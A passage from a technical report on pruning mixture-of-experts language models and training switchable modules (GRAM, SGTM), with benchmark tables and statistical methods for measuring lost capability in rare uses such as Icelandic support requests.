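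Some little-used experts are essential. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 1,664 experts that its router can choose from. When Ali and colleagues removed only expert 54 in layer 3, average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests fell to 62.1%, compared with 67.2% when they removed another expert from the same layer. Expert 54 is a "super expert," one of a very few that produce extremely large internal values. Of the scores they compared for choosing which experts to remove, only frequency of use would have led to its removal. Restoring it to the model pruned by frequency closed most of the accuracy gap with a model pruned using a better score.

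Removing this expert barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so a developer who checked only that would probably have missed the damage. Checking output size also misses some cases. In OLMoE, another small open model, the experts that MMLU performance depended on had outputs of ordinary size.

Other experts are essential to one subject. Dong and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts by gating score on mathematics, programming and science, then removed those in the top half for one subject but not the other two. The table gives the scores in percent.

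| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Removing the experts for one subject mainly hurt performance in that subject, so experts that look dispensable in a programming log can matter a good deal for mathematics. But the model kept some ability in every subject. Without its mathematics experts, it still solved two-thirds of a set of hard competition problems. This is a poor result for safety, because a loss of this size would annoy legitimate users but leave an attacker with most of the capability.

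### Pruning DeepSeek for one domain

Dong and colleagues then built EASY-EP, a pruning method that needs only 25 examples from a domain and the model's own answers to them. For each token, it multiplies an expert's weight by its output size, as REAP does, and then by 1 − cos(*h*, *h*′), where *h* and *h*′ are the model's internal representations of the token before and after the experts' output is added. Tokens that the experts hardly change therefore count for little. The expert's score is the sum over all tokens, so frequent use still raises it.

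DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6% on eight tests after one pruning method cut it from 256 experts per layer to 128, compared with 67.2% for the full model. Choosing experts by gating score gave 56.5%. Choosing them by how often each was used gave 31.6%, which was well above the 17.4% from random pruning but less than half the full model's score.

When EASY-EP left only 64 experts per layer, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 72.8% on the AIME 2024 problems, but its score on a medical licensing exam fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. The scores of DeepSeek-V3, a related model, fell less, averaging 49.2% compared with 54.1% for the full model.

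These averages come from a separate reduced model for each domain, tested on that domain. When a single version of DeepSeek-R1 with 128 experts was used for every domain, the average was 61.5%, and the score on a finance test fell from 82.1% to 58.0%. DeepSeek-V3 did better in the same test, where Dong and colleagues report that the reduced model beat the full one.

Five examples were enough to find more than 90% of the experts that a larger sample would pick, and 25 were enough to find 99%. This helps companies with few records. But this overlap doesn't show that 25 examples cover a company's needs, because they all came from one domain, and another sample from that domain will tend to have the same omissions.

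The version of EASY-EP for several domains divides each domain's expert scores by their total before adding the scores across domains, so every domain has equal influence however little text it supplies. This could protect rare uses. If the support company made Icelandic a separate domain, 25 Icelandic requests would count as much as all the English ones.

### REAP and OMP-MoE

REAP's results raise some doubt about whether low use is what makes an expert safe to delete. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) used REAP to remove a quarter of the 512 experts in each layer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The reduced model succeeded in 87 of 246 attempts at ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and the full model succeeded in 78, a difference that could easily be chance. The deleted experts had received 24.9% of the routing decisions on these puzzles, almost exactly what a random quarter would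 receive, so they were not little used on this task.

REAP scores each expert separately, though experts' outputs can reinforce or cancel one another. OMP-MoE, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *OMP-MoE*, takes this into account by choosing the experts to keep one at a time. At each step it adds the expert that brings the reduced layer's output closest to the original. If *R* is the part of the output still missing and *V* is an expert's weighted output over the calibration text, adding the expert reduces the squared error by

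2⟨*R*, *V*⟩ − ‖*V*‖²

where ⟨*R*, *V*⟩ is large when *R* and *V* point the same way.

Suppose three experts contribute 5, −4 and 2 to a layer whose output is their sum, 3. OMP-MoE first keeps the expert that contributes 2, because that leaves an error of only 1. A score based on size would have kept the 5. But OMP-MoE never drops an expert it has already kept, so it can miss the best combination. If the layer has room for two experts, the best pair is 5 and −4, with a total of 1 and an error of 2. OMP-MoE would instead add the 5 to the 2 it had already kept, for a total of 7 and an error of 4.

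There are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 experts out of 128, which is too many to check. OMP-MoE took under 11 minutes to choose experts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while an older search method took almost six hours.

Li and colleagues report that OMP-MoE preserved 59.6% of performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 26.5% for the best of the older methods. That is a big improvement, but losing about two-fifths of performance is still severe damage.

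Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, also fell. In the main comparison, which removed half the experts, Qwen's score fell from 0.778 to 0.605, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's fell from 0.551 to 0.273, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Averaged over six tests, Qwen kept 93.3% of its original score, but it kept only 78% on MMLU.

### How the calibration text changes the outcome

Ali and colleagues measured how much the choice of calibration text, which a developer uses to decide which experts to delete, matters. They deleted a quarter of the experts from three models, once after calibrating on general web text and once after calibrating on GSM8K's training problems. The table gives the GSM8K scores in percent.

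| Model | Full model | General text | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5 | 2.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5 | 24.6 | 37.8 |
| Moonlight | 73.8 | 32.6 | 73.8 |

In the general-text results, average outputs stood in for the deleted experts. Rerouting raised Moonlight's score to 42.8% but hardly helped the others.

The models calibrated on general text kept 92–97% of their original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 0–17% of their original scores on programming tests. A developer who relied on multiple-choice tests would therefore have approved models that had nearly lost the ability to write a working program.

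Ali and colleagues propose that mathematics probably survives because of routing concentration, meaning that mathematics problems use a narrower set of experts than general text does. In OLMoE, the least-used of the deleted experts received about 28 times fewer tokens per million from GSM8K than from general text. Their selection score includes how often each expert is used, so it deletes experts that mathematics problems hardly use. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, many experts will look idle in a narrow log like the support company's even though a broader sample would show them in use.

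General text and mathematics led to quite different deletions. When the researchers deleted half the experts, switching from general text to mathematics changed 30–35% of the experts chosen for deletion, while switching to a second sample of the same general text changed only 4–6%.

Two versions of a model can score very differently even when their lists of deleted experts are similar. Ali and colleagues compared two general text collections, C4 and Zyda-2, for calibrating DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With half the experts deleted, 86.2% of the deletions were the same, yet the model scored 22.95% on MMLU after calibration on C4 and 40.98% after calibration on Zyda-2. They attributed the mathematics results to routing concentration, but that does not explain this difference. The two versions also replaced the deleted experts with average outputs computed from different text, so the choice of experts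 may not be the whole cause. Each collection was tested in only one run.

Calibrating on mathematics instead of general text had mixed effects on other tasks. OLMoE, with half its experts chosen for mathematics and the rest deleted, scored 44.3% on GSM8K and averaged 54.0% on the nine multiple-choice tests. That average is far below the full model's 66.8% but slightly above the 51.5% it got when the researchers chose experts using general text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost accuracy on the multiple-choice tests when they switched from general text to mathematics.

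Programming results are even harder to predict. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), Benazir, Chen and colleagues used REAP to delete 30% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the model scored 0.281 after calibration on C4 and 0.720 after calibration on mathematics alone. On MBPP, a similar test, C4 calibration did better, scoring 0.524 against 0.264 for mathematics. Both tests measure much the same skill, so some of these differences probably come from how the model formats its answers.

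### Whether diverse text closes the gap

A developer who doesn't know all the uses of a model could calibrate on text that is as varied as possible. Salim and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They compared calibration on competition mathematics, general web text from C4, and a private Chinese collection covering 26 fields.

| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
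| None (full model) | 0.365 | 0.563 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.408 | 0.585 |
| C4 | 0.389 | 0.617 |
| Private collection | 0.405 | 0.611 |

The private collection came close to the best score on both tests, so diverse text nearly closed what was already a small gap. All three reduced models also beat the full one, which suggests that these tests detected little damage. MathQA is multiple-choice, so the model doesn't have to write out a solution as it does on GSM8K. OLMoE lost almost all of its GSM8K score with Zyda-2, which is also broad text. Diverse calibration text is a sensible default when the uses are unknown, but it can't be relied on to preserve a particular skill.

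Salim and colleagues found that once a calibration set had a small number of examples, adding more of the same kind of text did not consistently help.

They also tested how well a model calibrated only in English kept its other languages. It held up well in Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese when they deleted a moderate share of the experts. With heavier pruning, its scores fell faster than when they calibrated it in each language. The results are mildly encouraging for Icelandic, since experts do not seem to divide neatly by language. But all the languages tested are widely used, and the model probably has less redundant capacity for Icelandic.

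A company that only wants to save memory may not need to delete experts. It can instead keep them all at lower precision by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Ali and colleagues compared the two methods at about the same total size. After general calibration, storing every expert at 3 bits per weight scored higher than deleting a quarter of them and storing the rest at 4 bits, by 1.3 points on OLMoE and 1.7 on Moonlight, with most of the difference on MMLU. Deletion was better only when the researchers knew in advance what the model would be used for. When they calibrated everything on mathematics, deletion scored higher on GSM8K, by 4.3 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

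## Training models with modules that can be switched off

To prune a capability, a developer must first find it inside a finished model, where it often shares neurons or experts with other capabilities. A developer who trains a model from the start can instead choose which weights will hold a capability. During pretraining, text on a chosen subject updates a group of weights set aside for that subject, and the developer can later switch that group off.

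### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this technique in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, so the developer controls which parts of the network learn from that example. A part whose mask is zero learns nothing from the example but can still help with the prediction.

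In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The usual alternative is data filtering, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers treat it as the standard for judging other methods because the model never trains on the unwanted text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and preserved useful abilities.

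But a developer who wants to offer several combinations of subjects needs a separate training run for each. Filters also make mistakes. As Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

Gradient routing works better when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in a language model's internal activity, and found that related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. In this effect, which they call absorption, unlabelled text on a subject tends to update the weights that already specialise in it.

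### How GRAM works

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use gradient routing for several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to every feed-forward layer of an untrained model, one for each chosen subject. The rest of the model is the core. If *h* is the input to a layer, the layer computes

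*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*_N *E*_N(*h*)

where *E*₁ is the core's part of the layer, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router as in a mixture-of-experts model. The label on the training text determines which modules run.

Suppose a developer creates one module for virology and another for Lisp. Whenever the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The virology module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The Lisp module neither runs nor learns.

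On every batch of general text, training runs and updates the core. Occasionally, it also runs and updates one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with modules switched on.

After training, the developer can serve any capability profile (a list of the subjects a deployment should have) by running the core with the modules for those subjects and switching off the rest. This is a restriction if the developer keeps the unused modules for other customers. Deleting them from a copy of the model, for example before publishing its weights, is a removal.

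### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text on each subject, then convert the error into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its error about 100 times along the way. To these points they fit a curve,

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of training steps and the other letters are constants. They use the curve to find the step at which the ordinary model had the same error as the model they are testing. Dividing this by the ordinary model's final step gives the compute ratio. If the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and had already matched the tested model at step 60,000, the ratio is 0.6.

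A small difference in error can make a large difference to the compute ratio, because errors fall slowly late in training. With *s*₀ = 0 and *α* = 0.1, for instance, an error 5% above the ordinary model's gives a ratio of 1.05^(−10), or about 0.61. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model answers 60% as many questions.

The ratio for a removed subject also stays well above zero, even in a filtered model, which was never trained on the subject, because a model learns the grammar and most of the vocabulary from general text. The filtered model's ratio is therefore the useful baseline.

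### The story experiment

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million synthetic children's stories in 48 topic categories. They gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, and used the other 44 to train the core. The model had 26 million weights.

The researchers compared it with five models trained on filtered data: one on the core topics alone, and four on the core topics plus one extra topic each. They also tested LoRA modules added to a model trained on the core topics, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text more random. The table gives average compute ratios over three training runs. The last column shows what happened when the researchers tried to recover the removed topics by fine-tuning.

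| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results matched those of data filtering to within the margin of error, and it needed one training run instead of five. MaxEnt mostly hid the model's knowledge of the topics instead of removing it, since fine-tuning brought almost all of it back.

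One sample story begins with a boy named Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model has him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and find tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The story is still fluent with the module off, so a reader could easily miss the loss.

Letting GRAM's core learn from the four special topics gives users who keep a topic a better model but makes removal less effective. The ratio was 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed ones when the core never learned from them, and 1.04 and 0.89 when it always did. Running random modules on general text also has to be done in moderation. Without it, the core's ratio was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module ran on every batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio with all of them off fell to 0.79.

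### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights and four modules. Roland and colleagues trained the core on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, scientific papers and code in languages other than Lisp. Each module's subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. They chose Lisp to represent a niche or private codebase, which makes it the experiment's closest example of a rare use.

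With a fifth of the training compute, GRAM again came close to data filtering on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. It also resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. LoRA modules did about as well as GRAM here, although the researchers think that such small amounts of specialist text favour LoRA. With its module fully on, GRAM's ratio for virology was about 0.98.

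GRAM saves on training and avoids running five separate models for customers with different needs, but it does not make an individual model cheaper to run. Its core was as large as the ordinary model, and each of its four modules added 49 million weights, so deleting all four leaves a model of the ordinary size. Keeping them all takes about a quarter more memory.

#### Several modules at once

In the main experiments, at most one module ran at a time during training, but Roland and colleagues report that the modules work well together. The model did as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. Adding several LoRA modules together generally made the model worse, and the researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. If every combination works, four modules give 16 profiles, which would take 16 training runs with data filtering. The published comparison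 covers only the virology module alone and all four together.

#### Missing labels

Developers rarely have accurate labels for all their training text, so Roland and colleagues removed half the labels before training models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran the core and every module on that text and updated them all.

With all the modules off, GRAM's ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This is the best evidence for GRAM over filtering, and absorption probably explains it. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers also had to shrink the modules to get good results, and they removed labels at random. A real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, and the researchers list such errors as an open question.

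#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training data for the larger ones. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by getting better at general language, which it also learns from the core text, while a larger model learns more that is specific to virology.

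The widening gap is measured against an ordinary model of the same size. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues say that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. That matters for safety because an attacker cares about what the model can do, not how it compares with an ordinary model. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights, and a change in training method made the largest GRAM model's score on the kept subject unusually high.

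### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues had published a related method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in December 2025. It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens) for one unwanted subject. When text is labeled as being about that subject, the whole model runs, but training updates only the reserved weights. When text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are off and training updates the others. When the subject is uncertain, the whole model runs and training updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

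#### Removing Spanish

In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. At every labelling error rate they tried, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, though it also made the model's English somewhat worse.

When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With its Spanish module removed, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models.

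This experiment comes closer than any other on such modules to removing Icelandic from the support assistant, and it shows that a language can have its own weights. But Spanish made up more than half of the training tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language with very little text could be isolated as cleanly.

#### Removing biology

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that left biology articles out of the training text and a strict filter that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

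SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. On general knowledge, the resulting model performed like an ordinary one trained with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent reduction was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Removing biology thus considerably weakened performance in related subjects, where many legitimate questions would fall.

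The removed biology knowledge was hard to recover. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to return the SGTM model to the ordinary model's level, compared with 50 after RMU, an unlearning method for finished models. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. However, some of the SGTM model's biology knowledge came back faster at first than that of filtered models that were equally weak in general knowledge, so part of the removal may have been superficial.

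SGTM's main version would poorly serve users who are allowed to use its biology knowledge, because even before removal the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Looser masking reduced this loss to the equivalent of 30% less compute, and removal still eliminated most of the biology knowledge. GRAM's virology module performed much better when switched on, though the two experiments used different models and data.

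Both studies measured only how well models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or carry out dangerous tasks. People can also supply missing knowledge in a prompt, for example by pasting in virology papers. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this. Roland and colleagues argue on LessWrong that removal still helps, because a company that runs its own model can monitor what users paste in.

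### Choosing modules before anyone has used the model

With GRAM, the developer has to choose the modules before pretraining, when the model has no users, so a log like the support company's would come too late. The developer could consult an earlier model's logs, but these would have all the gaps described above, and fixing a mistake would take another training run.

Most companies start from somebody else's model, so they could switch off only the modules its maker had chosen. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments that route updates into modules added to frozen pretrained models with up to 32 billion weights. This can isolate what a company teaches the model later, but everything already in the frozen weights, including Icelandic, stays there.

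GRAM is a form of active scoping, since every capability without its own module goes into the core and stays. If the maker did not create an Icelandic module, the support company cannot switch Icelandic off, however rarely its customers use it. This protects unforeseen rare uses much better than pruning with a log does. The protection may be incomplete, because Roland and colleagues measured the core as a whole, and a small loss in one rare language would hardly change the average.

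The number of modules is also small compared with the thousands of task types in a usage log. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 modules in the story model. As the number grew, performance on kept and core topics stayed roughly constant, but removal became somewhat less effective, probably because each topic had less training text. They did not test more than four modules on realistic data.

Once a model has modules, a company can use a log of requests to help decide which ones to switch on. The support company might find no request that needs Lisp and leave that module off. If a customer later needed Lisp, the company could turn the module back on, but it would have to decide separately who gets a module back.

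The modules may not stay separate through the rest of a product's development. A support assistant needs further training to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues have not tested whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not used the method in its production models when the work was published in July 2026.

A rare request may also require knowledge from two modules. Suppose a hospital employee asks how to protect a database of virus samples from intruders. She needs some virology and some cybersecurity, so a profile with only one of these modules might give her a poor answer. Switching on both would probably help, but would also give her everything else in the two subjects, which is more than least privilege allows. Roland and colleagues tested the modules on text from one subject at a time, so their results do not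 show how well two modules work together on a single question.

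## Measuring the loss in rare uses

Whichever method the support company uses to reduce its model, it has to find out what the model can no longer do. Average success over all requests will hardly show this.

### Retention and coverage

Let *s*₀(*t*) be the original model's score on task type *t* and *s*(*t*) the reduced model's score. Retention is

*R*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) / *s*₀(*t*)

If success on Icelandic requests falls from 90% to 30%, retention is one third.

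This ratio is misleading when a model can score by guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that falls from 50% to 25% has a retention of one half, although it now does no better than chance. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, therefore subtract the chance score *κ* from both results:

(*s*(*t*) − *κ*) / (*s*₀(*t*) − *κ*)

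In the example, this gives zero. Retention is also unreliable when the original model was bad at a task. If the original got 6 questions out of 100 right and the reduced model gets 4, retention is 67%, but the difference could easily be luck.

Coverage is the share of legitimate task types on which the reduced model still meets a stated standard, *τ*:

*C* = (number of task types with *s*(*t*) ≥ *τ*) / (number of task types)

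Suppose the company requires 80% success on each of 50 task types, and the reduced model meets this standard on 46, which is 92% coverage. If the original model met the standard on 48, the reduction caused a net loss of two task types.

Coverage gives Icelandic the same weight as any other task, however few people use it. But it does not distinguish a task with a 79% success rate from one with a rate of zero, and it leaves out any task type the company has failed to list.

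### Three ways to weigh a loss

To combine the losses on different tasks into one figure, the company has to give each task a weight, *w*(*t*). The total loss is then

Σ *w*(*t*) × (*s*₀(*t*) − *s*(*t*))

Suppose the company has won new customers in Iceland, and Icelandic requests have risen from ten a month to 200, or 0.002% of traffic. After pruning, success on these requests falls from 90% to 30%, so 120 more tasks fail each month. Average success over all requests drops by only 0.0012 percentage points.

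The table compares this loss with two others. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Requests a month | Success before and after | Extra failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English billing questions | 5,000,000 | 95.0%, 94.9% | 5,000 | €2 | €10,000 |
| Icelandic requests | 200 | 90%, 30% | 120 | €5 | €600 |
| Locking an intruder out of an account | 2,000 | 95%, 85% | 200 | €300 | €60,000 |

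If the company weights tasks by traffic, the English questions are the biggest loss, because they produce the most extra failures. If it weights every task type equally, Icelandic is the biggest loss, because success fell furthest there. If it multiplies each task's traffic by the harm of one failure, account security is the biggest loss.

Traffic weights help predict how many more customers will need a human agent, but they count 120 failures spread over thousands of customers the same as 120 failures among a few dozen. An English-speaking customer who gets a rare bad answer will probably succeed by asking again, while an Icelandic-speaking customer will probably fail again.

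Weighting task types equally protects small groups, but the average then depends on how the company divides up its tasks. The loss in Icelandic lowers the average by 20 points if Icelandic is one of three task types, but by only 0.06 points if it is one of 1,000.

Harm weights are closest to what the company should care about, but somebody has to guess how much a failure harms the customer. They also give Icelandic the smallest loss of the three, because few people use it and most of its failures are minor.

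A sensible compromise is to set a minimum standard for every task type, with a higher standard where failures are dangerous, and to consider traffic only when choosing between models that meet all the standards.

### What an average can hide

Developers of pruned models often report an average score over a few public tests. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (June 2026) measured how much such an average can hide.

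The researchers used SparseGPT to set 60% of the weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B to zero, with no further training. They varied only the source of the calibration set, which always had 128 passages. They tried 15 public collections one at a time, including web text, encyclopedia articles, programs and mathematics problems, and then some mixtures. They tested the pruned models on nine benchmarks in four groups and averaged the results over eight random seeds.

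They calculated retention as above, but added a tiny number to the original model's score to avoid dividing by zero. They averaged retention within each group, then averaged the four groups with equal weight. The table gives some of the results in percent. MetaMath, like GSM8K, is a collection of mathematics problems.

| Calibration set | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
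| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

Depending on the choice, average accuracy on the two common-sense tests ranged from 65.95% to 68.80%, a spread of 2.85 percentage points, while retention on code had a spread of 51.9 points. None of the common-sense questions required writing a program, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the choice hardly mattered.

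Testing more abilities helps, but an average can still hide losses in some abilities behind gains in others. With Wanda instead of SparseGPT, four calibration sets gave average retention between 34.0% and 34.9%, but they differed by about 7 points on general ability, 7 on code and 6 on mathematics.

#### How far a balanced calibration set helped

The balanced mixture took a quarter of its passages from each of the four groups. It beat all 15 single collections, and its advantage over C4 grew from 4.6 points with 30% of the weights removed to 18.8 points with 60% removed. It also beat the single collections tested on Qwen2.5-7B and on a LLaMA model with 70 billion weights, and it did well on a second set of tests not used to build it.

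Even so, the 8-billion-weight model lost nearly half its score on code and more than three-fifths of its score on mathematics. Wanda retained only 37.8% with the mixture and 34.0% with C4. Pruning less protected these abilities more reliably. With 30% of the weights removed, SparseGPT retained 97.9% with the mixture and 93.3% even with C4.

The mixture also protected abilities much less when it did not include them. When the researchers left out the code passages, code retention fell from 52.3% to 19.9%. A rare use that nobody thought to put in the calibration set would also be less protected. The researchers tested only in English, so they did not measure the effect of omitting a language from the calibration set.

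The case for the balanced mixture depends partly on giving the four abilities equal weight. Suppose 99% of a company's requests need general ability and 1% need code. When retention is weighted by traffic, the model calibrated on C4 scores 60.1% and the one calibrated on the mixture scores 59.6%. The company would choose C4 and lose almost all of the model's programming ability. If the company instead counted how many abilities meet a standard of 50% retention, the C4 model would pass on two of the four and the mixture model on three.

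A company that has no suitable text for a rare use might use the original model to generate some. The researchers had each model generate passages for the four groups, then selected varied passages of suitable difficulty. Average retention was 57.1% on LLaMA, slightly lower than with the mixture of real text, and 75.8% on Qwen, slightly higher. The support company could generate Icelandic requests this way, although the result would depend on how good the model's Icelandic already was.

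### How many trials a rare task needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in Icelandic success from *p*₀ = 90% to *p*₁ = 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If it tests the two models on separate sets of requests, the usual formula for the number of trials per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

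This gives 196, or about 200. A random sample would need 10 million requests, the month's whole traffic, to include 200 in Icelandic. The company therefore has to sample rare tasks deliberately, for example by running a language detector over the log and keeping every Icelandic request. The fall from 90% to 30% is much easier to detect and would usually show up in about a dozen trials of each model.

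#### Giving both models the same requests

The company needs fewer requests if it gives the same ones to both models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test, a statistical test from 1947, to this comparison. The test uses only the requests on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Let *b* be the number on which only the original succeeds, and *c* the number on which only the reduced model succeeds. If the reduced model is no worse, *b* should be about half of *b* + *c*, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

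Suppose the company runs 200 Icelandic requests through both models. Only the original succeeds on 30, only the reduced model succeeds on 10, and the outcomes match on the other 160. The reduced model's success rate is therefore ten percentage points lower. If both models were equally likely to succeed where their outcomes differ, the original would do better on 30 or more of those 40 requests with a probability of about 0.1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

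From the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the chance of detecting a fall, the number of requests needed is about

*N* = (1.64 + 0.84)² × *f* / *δ*²

where *f* is the share of requests on which one model succeeds and the other fails, and *δ* is the fall in success. With *f* = 20% and *δ* = 10 points, 124 requests are enough. Part of the saving comes from testing only for a fall, not for a change in either direction.

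Pruning does not cause every difference between the original and pruned models' answers. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can answer a request differently on different hardware, or when the request is processed alongside different ones. The company should run the original model twice on the same requests to see how often its answers differ.

The scoring method can also greatly change measured accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same outputs from one model, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer. The model's measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23% to 57%.

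#### Showing that a loss is small

A small test will often miss a real loss, so finding no significant fall in performance does not prove that the reduced model is as good as the original. Singh argues that developers should state in advance how large a difference they would accept, then test whether they can rule out anything larger. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence he audited included such a margin.

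Ruling out a small loss takes many more trials. In 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public records, a median of 12% of answers changed between right and wrong. He calculates that, at that rate, a developer needs at least 1,855 questions to show that two models are within two percentage points of each other. The support company would need more than nine months to receive that many Icelandic requests. If it only needs to show that success has fallen by no more than five points, about 300 requests would be enough.

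The median share of changed answers in Singh's collection was about five times the median change in accuracy, because most of the new errors and new successes cancelled out. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same score, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues had called such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which found that compressed models could behave quite differently from the originals at similar accuracy. If the new errors are in Icelandic and the new successes in English, average accuracy can stay the same even though the model has become worse for customers who use Icelandic.

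Someone still has to judge whether a changed answer is worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can stay close to the original without matching its accuracy, or match its accuracy without staying close. Comparing the two models' answers helps choose which ones an Icelandic speaker should read.

When examples of a task are too scarce to test, the company might estimate the loss from results on other tasks. Wang and Bagci used four tasks to gauge how badly compression had damaged a model, then predicted its accuracy on 12 others from how easily random damage had impaired each one. The median error was 11–12 percentage points, compared with 20–21 when they assumed that every ability declined equally. The method is too imprecise to detect a ten-point fall. It also works only for short answers, and somebody must already have measured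 how fragile the task is in that model or a similar one.

### Testing before and after release

The company can combine five kinds of test, which have different blind spots.

#### Logs from other seasons and customers

Before pruning, the company should set aside all requests from some customers and some months for testing. If it sets aside single requests at random, the same customers and months will appear in both the test data and the calibration set, so both will have the same gaps. Testing on separate months could show whether a model pruned on June's log can still explain an annual tax statement.

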